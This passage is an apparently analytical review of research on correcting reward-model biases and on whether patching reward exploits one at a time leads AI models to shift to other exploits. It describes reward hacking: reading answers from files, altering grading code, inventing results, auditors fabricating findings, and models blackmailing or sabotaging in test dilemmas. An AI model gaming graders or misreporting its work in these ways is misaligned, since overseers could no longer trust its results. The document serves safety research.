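Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of those five, the corrections just described, the evidence comes from the re-test. Another 12 tested the resulting policy and found that quality improved, but didn't report changes in a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in the policy's quality.

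None of the 30 papers therefore provided the evidence needed to certify success under the taxonomy, though this doesn't mean their methods failed. In the 12 with better policies, the correction may have succeeded completely, or another bias may have grown by too little to cancel the gain. The taxonomy's standard is also stricter than the one the papers set out to meet. The most useful finding is probably that none of them measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, even though there is an obvious way a length penalty could affect it.

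The paper recommends testing each correction with at least two starting policies of different origins and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality falls, developers should also try weaker versions of the correction. The full correction was too strong if a weaker version improves quality, but if none does, the correction has probably removed something useful. For example, length often indicates thoroughness, so removing all its influence can remove a real signal of quality.

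### Correcting many features together

A developer can also subtract several features at once. With simple linear corrections to a fixed reward, subtracting length and flattery together gives the same result as subtracting one after the other. The order can matter if the corrections are nonlinear, or if the developer recalculates each one from a reward that has changed. In either case, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, training on a reward that no longer depends on any listed feature in the audit data can still shift those features in the policy.

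Other methods try to avoid listing the unwanted features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, which starts from the qualities that make an answer good. A language model lists these qualities, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one quality at a time. The reward model trains on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with the better version marked as the winner.

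Crome also takes pairs of answers, attaches an unrelated question to each pair and labels it a tie. Neither answer is any good for the new question, so their differences in length or style should not affect the scores. If d is the difference in score, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

which is lowest when d = 0. One possible weakness is that the reward model could learn to give equal scores whenever the answers are irrelevant, and still favour length when they are relevant. The ties did help in practice, since every version with ties or other neutral pairs did better than one trained without them.

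With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares answers in pairs, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method that also uses neutral pairs. Srivastava and colleagues also tested 23 changes that should not affect an answer's quality, such as paraphrases and irrelevant code, and Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21. Crome had not trained on these changes specifically, so this tests features outside its list. But the test still uses fixed answers, and the theorem shows that such tests cannot certify success.

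Best-of-N selection comes closer to what the theorem requires. When each reward model chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 21.9%, with the rest tied. The answers Crome chose also complied with fewer harmful requests and refused harmless ones about as often. This is useful evidence about off-target effects, since a correction could also change refusals. The main results don't include changes in length, confidence or sycophancy, and language models used as judges can themselves prefer long answers.

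Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised model, the error from training on rewritten answers grows only slowly with the number of unwanted features. The proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a real quality never changes an unwanted feature. In practice, making an answer clearer may well make it longer. The researchers designed the ties partly for such cases, so the proof doesn't cover one of the main problems the method has to solve.

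In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden factors generate each answer, and that some measure of the unwanted feature, such as length, is available. If length affects the length-dependent factors in sufficiently varied ways, a network can recover all the information in the factors that are independent of length. A reward model that uses only this information cannot respond to length.

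The guarantee applies only to the named feature. A confident tone unrelated to length would stay in the recovered information, and the reward model could still use it. Because thorough answers tend to be longer, the method would discard thoroughness along with length, which could cause overcorrection.

A second theorem does not require naming the unwanted feature and uses disagreements between annotators instead. It assumes that each annotator's judgement is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and shows that the factors all annotators share can be recovered. These shared factors are the real qualities only if every annotator cares about every real quality and no unwanted feature influences all annotators. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all annotators would look the same as a real quality, which is a serious limitation if most people are swayed by length or confidence.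 Their experiments use only the version with a named feature, so they don't test whether the method removes biases that nobody has named.

*Selective Tie Learning* uses ties, which are pairs of equally good answers with the winner picked at random. They help explain how a tie could itself cause substitution. Training on a tie changes the model's weights along the difference between the two answers, with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the rewards the model assigns them. If the model already assigns them equal rewards, the tie has no effect.

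Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 3 and confidence a weight of 1, and two answers are labeled a tie. One answer is one unit longer, and the other is one unit more confident, so the longer answer scores two points higher. Training on the tie reduces this difference by lowering the weight on length and raising the weight on confidence by the same amount, say to 2.9 and 1.1.

Whether this helps depends on how much the two features vary in ordinary answers. The paper measures total reliance as the average squared contribution of the unwanted features to score differences. If confidence varies three times as much as length, and the two are unrelated, total reliance in this example rises from 3² × 1 + 1² × 9 = 18 to 2.9² × 1 + 1.1² × 9 = 19.3. If the two features vary equally, total reliance falls from 10 to about 9.6.

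The paper derives a formula for the effect of each tie, including how the rest of the training data pulls the weights back. In simulations, the formula correctly predicted whether a tie would raise or lower total reliance 99.8% of the time, so developers can use it to choose the ties that should help most. Picking the ties with the largest reward differences needs less computation and did about as well in most tests.

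In one test, a small Llama model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the better choice, apart from some fixed noise. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, predicted it only in training. When these seven correlations were reversed, the model was 92.1% accurate after training with 500 ties chosen by the cheaper selection rule, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another test, emojis usually marked the safer of two answers in training but the less safe one in testing. Accuracy was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

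Each hotel tie replaced all seven details together, and the test reversed all seven correlations, so the result is good evidence that the model relied less on the seven details as a whole. It could still have relied more on one of them, and ruling that out would require a separate test for each detail. The emoji test measured accuracy against its one planted cue, so it can't show whether the treated model became more sensitive to length or tone.

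## Does the pattern predict failure for one-at-a-time fixes in AI training?

When developers find that a model earns reward in a way they did not intend, they often change the reward or the task to stop it, then continue training. The results on images and text suggest an argument for why this might fail:

1. A trained model has learned several proxies for what its developers wanted.
2. A fix removes one of them.
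3. Training still rewards the others.
4. The model therefore shifts to another proxy.

Predicting that one-at-a-time fixes will fail also requires assuming that some remaining proxy earns more reward than the intended behaviour. In Alavi's linear model, an engineer can leave shortcuts untreated as long as the core feature outweighs them all. Similarly, if doing a task properly earns more reward than any remaining proxy, further training should favour doing it properly.

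In the mid-2010s Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, described an older form of this argument, the problem of the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose an AI has the goal of making people happy, and its best plan is to give everyone an addictive drug. If programmers forbid that drug, its next-best plan may be to give everyone a similar drug that the rule doesn't mention. This version requires only one wrong goal and the ability to search for plans, not several learned proxies. Developers could in principle list several proxies and treat them all, but a longer list of forbidden drugs would leave the wrong goal in place.

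### How removing one exploit can help another

An exploit is a way of earning reward without doing what the developers wanted. Whether it spreads during reinforcement learning depends on how common it is at the start and how much more it earns than the alternatives. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), predictions based on both quantities were more accurate than predictions based on starting frequency alone. A related equation predicts that reward rises faster when attempts at the same task earn more varied rewards. Across 318 training runs, its predicted gains in each part of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

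A simplified example with invented numbers shows what such selection implies for fixes. Each behaviour's share of the model's attempts is proportional to its starting share times e^(tr), where r is its reward and t is the amount of training. The reward is 1 for honest work, 1.5 for exploit A and 1.4 for exploit B. The fix cuts A's reward to zero before training begins.

| Behaviour | Share before training (%) | t = 10, no fix (%) | t = 10, A fixed (%) | t = 20, A fixed (%) |
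|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 90 | 6 | 62 | 3 |
| Exploit A | 9 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit B | 1 | 4 | 38 | 97 |

At t = 10, the fix makes both exploit B and honest work about ten times as common. The ratio between them doesn't change, because A had been crowding out both.

B takes over later because its reward is higher than that of honest work and training continues. If its reward were 1 or less, it would never exceed its starting ratio of 1 to 90. A developer who tested the model at t = 10 could reasonably call the fix a partial success, and one who tested it at t = 20 would call it a failure. The example leaves out exploits the model discovers during training, which would make the developer's position worse.

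### Patching loopholes while training continues

SocioHack tests what happens when patching and training alternate. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. They removed the historical amendments and trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write plans that score well under the original rules. A second language model predicts and scores each plan's outcome. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, and training continues under all the rules added so far.

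The trained model's plans covered 61.25% of the loopholes that the historical amendments had closed. The table compares this with two methods that made the same number of attempts without training.

| Method | Patches added? | Model trained? | Covered by the first successful plan (%) | Covered by all plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of sampling | No | No | 33.75 | 53.75 |
| Repeated prompting | Yes | No | 31.87 | 42.81 |
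| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 44.37 | 61.25 |

The untrained model covered 53.75% without any patches, so most of the headline figure does not depend on patching. Training with patches added 7.5 points. The trained model's first successful plan alone covered 44.37%, before the system had patched any of its plans. One broad plan can match several amendments, although Liu, Mou and colleagues warn that their automated judge may give broad plans too much credit. Only the remaining 17 points, which came from later plans, could reflect a shift from one loophole to another.

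The reward also encourages the model to search for new loopholes. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. Any other plan earns between 0 and 1 for its rank among the plans in its group, plus a bonus of 0.5, or of 1 if it beats the best score so far. These plans are rewarded for their scores whether or not they respect the purpose of the rules. The design therefore guarantees the premises that training still rewards the other proxies and that they can earn more reward than the intended behaviour. SocioHack is good evidence that a model can keep finding loopholes under these conditions, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates those conditions.

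When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the rule systems, the number of loopholes found kept rising despite the patches. They conclude that finding and patching loopholes does not settle into a stable state. That is plausible, but a cumulative count cannot fall, and scores in most of the five systems peaked early. Some later plans scored low, so the patches may have made exploiting loopholes less rewarding even though they didn't stop it.

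Many of those later plans kept the same underlying exploit but adapted it to the wording of the patches. This fits Yudkowsky's version better than a shift between separate proxies. The treatments for word overlap in language inference also addressed only part of the shortcut they targeted.

Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed how many of the historical loopholes the model eventually found. The main results do not include a model trained on the same reward without patches. That comparison would help show whether patching itself directs the model's search for loopholes.

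Training with patches also did not always do better. On 20 rule systems set in invented worlds, it covered 52.1% of the planted loopholes, compared with 60.6% for one round of sampling without patches. Liu, Mou and colleagues suggest that real regulations contain several interacting weaknesses, while the invented ones mostly contain just the planted loophole, so there is less left to find after a patch.

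### Closing exploits in the environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides evidence against the argument. The benchmark gives AI agents multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or analysing logs, in an environment where they can run code and read files. An agent can do the work or use an exploit, such as reading the answer from a nearby file, altering the code that measures its performance or inventing an intermediate result. Thaman tested 13 models before and after four changes to the environment.

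| Change to the environment | Exploit rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| Randomise intermediate outputs | 5.2 |
| Verify each step | 4.4 |
| Remove access to unnecessary files | 4.1 |
| Protect the grader and check outputs strictly | 3.8 |
| All four | 0.8 |

Together, the changes cut exploits by 87.7% in relative terms. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could usually do the work without the exploits.

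The results for single changes are more relevant to one-at-a-time fixes. Each change lowered the total from 6.5%, so agents did not always replace a blocked exploit with another. If replacement were common, each change would probably achieve little alone, and the combination would achieve much more than the sum of the separate effects. Worst-group accuracy on Alavi's cat and dog pictures followed that pattern. In Thaman's benchmark, however, the separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the 5.7 points from all four changes together, so some exploits seem to be blocked by more than one change.

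That doesn't rule out some replacement. If each change had independently removed the same share of exploits in the combination as it did alone, 1.3% would have remained instead of 0.8%. The total could also fall while one kind of exploit became more common. Measuring the rate of each kind of exploit under each change would show whether this happened.

A larger limitation is that Thaman did not retrain the models in the hardened environment. An agent could look for another exploit during a task, but training could not reinforce what it found. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether continued training rewards the remaining proxies. It corresponds to testing the model immediately after the fix in the worked example above. All 13 models also date from 2024 and 2025, and Thaman expects hardening to help less as models get better at finding subtle exploits, unless the evaluations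 keep improving too.

Exploit rates rose in all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks, from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The harder versions offered the same exploits but took more work to solve honestly. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. The starting rates come from the original environment, so the increase doesn't show that hardening failed. It supports the missing premise in the argument, since exploits became more common when honest work took more effort by comparison.

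Changing the reward can also work when training continues. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They tried two ways of scoring each investigation on its own, and the auditor gamed both, by inventing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which was more robust. They also had to include models with nothing to find, which kept false alarms rare.

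With the best version of this training, audit quality rose over three passes through the data and exceeded that of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 (72.7 vs. 68.0). A reward could therefore work even though two others had failed. But Rosu and Wang changed the form of the reward and added counterexamples instead of patching each trick, so their success better supports redesigning a reward than correcting it one flaw at a time.

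### Narrow and broad fixes

How well a fix generalizes can depend on the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that included careful ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%.

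This training nearly eliminated the behaviour on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much better aligned in general.

The gains from a different dataset did carry over. In that dataset, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI gives thoughtful advice instead of acting on its own. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice improved results on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the answers seems to have been crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave,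 the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Neither result is a case of one proxy replacing another. Training on test-like dilemmas did not help on the audits, but the whac-a-mole effect would require other behaviour to get worse. The argument's premises may not apply to this behaviour, which Kutasov and colleagues think training had never rewarded. Their safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so in unfamiliar situations the model probably reverted to patterns from its earlier training on text, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

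OpenAI also reports that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved alignment broadly. Together with the advice experiment, this is reasonable evidence that developers don't always have to treat each form of misbehaviour separately. It is weaker evidence about misbehaviour that training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning exploits in environments that encourage them.

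### One general habit instead of many proxies

The argument assumes that a model has learned separate proxies. It could instead learn one general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Each exploit would then be an example of this habit, and a patch would change the model's behavior in that setting without removing the habit.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and the company's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with these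 preferences reversed. If the copies then behave differently, each favoring what its own grader rewards, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

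| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing (%) | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version responded much more to the grader's supposed preference. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly chose the programming style that the grader supposedly liked over the one that users or the company's leadership liked. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. That makes it less likely that later versions simply absorb any new information more readily.

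Training on particular exploits can apparently also make a model more sensitive to graders in tests it has not trained on. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 points before such training to 86 points after it.

These results may not hold for all models. The growth during training was observed in a single series of models, and its strength varied between evaluations. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that training could favour, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

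If a model does seek reward, the usual remedy for a shortcut is hard to apply. Developers can train an image classifier on pictures with misleading backgrounds. For a reward-seeking model, they would need to add tasks in which satisfying the grader earns less reward than doing what the developers want. But the grader sets the reward, so a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement always earns a high reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more varied training tasks would be enough. The training data are ambiguous in the same way as in Alavi's proof about birds and backgrounds.

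Patching exploits one at a time could even favour the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose training has ten stages, each with a different exploit that adds 1 point to the reward until developers patch it, while the general habit adds 0.8 points at every stage. Each exploit then adds 1 point in total, and the habit adds 8. The habit could therefore spread further than any of the exploits, even if it was rare at the start. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to reach a related hypothesis, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

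SocioHack provides weak evidence in the same direction. A model trained only on the historical rules found more loopholes in unfamiliar rule systems than models trained directly on those systems, by more than 15 points at its best stage. Picking the best stage exaggerates the advantage, but the model had apparently learned something general about finding loopholes. However, it may have gained the skill without a motive to use it. It might look for loopholes only when a task rewards finding them.

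None of these studies tests whether patching causes reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues compared amounts of training, not numbers of patches. A direct experiment would train three copies of a model on the same tasks for the same length of time. Developers would leave the exploits open for the first copy, patch them as they appear for the second, and close all the known ones before training the third. They would then measure each kind of exploit separately and run the grader-sensitivity test on each copy.

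If one-at-a-time patching mainly moves a model between separate proxies, the untreated exploits should become more common in the copy patched this way. If it encourages a general habit of seeking reward, that copy should also become the most sensitive to what the grader appears to reward, even where no known exploit exists. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which might help separate the effect of the patches from that of longer training.

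### What carries over from image classifiers

The most useful lesson from the image experiments is probably that developers need to measure each known proxy separately, before and after a fix. Treating several flaws together also seems to help in AI training, as it did in the image experiments, since Thaman's four changes achieved much more together than any did alone. But four differences limit how far results on classifiers can predict the effects of correcting an AI system's training.

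An image classifier trains on a fixed set of pictures, so once a shortcut no longer predicts the label in that set, the classifier cannot produce new pictures in which it does. A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own attempts, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that was too rare for anyone to notice before the fix. A shift to another shortcut is therefore more likely than in the image experiments, provided the new behaviour scores higher than doing the task as intended. Bias substitution can also arise this way.

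An engineer can address every shortcut planted in an image dataset and check the result, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to exploit a reward. In SocioHack, 12.8% of the distinct plans for historical rules matched none of the known amendments, although some may not be real loopholes. Thaman treats the benchmark's exploit rates as lower bounds because its detection rules could miss new kinds of exploit.

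In UrbanCars, the type of car determines the correct answer, but people often disagree about what an AI system should do, and the measure of good behaviour can itself be wrong. When Kutasov and colleagues used a reward model to select good responses to the dilemmas, it worked worse than a language model that only checked whether the AI had avoided the unethical action. They think the reward model was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in that setting. OpenAI says its beneficial traits are a starting point for research and do not settle which values AI should have. When people disagree about the right behaviour, developers may not be able to tell whether a change is a new problem or an improvement.

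**Keeping earlier fixes.** SocioHack keeps every earlier patch, just as PEEL keeps every accepted edit, yet some exploits still worked after being adapted to the patches' wording. Large language models are also trained in several stages, and a later stage may weaken what an earlier one taught. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that stage also targeted harmless behaviour. In separate work on AI agents that fix alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That test would be harder, because such tasks can reward exploits without rewarding the behaviour the fix was meant to protect.
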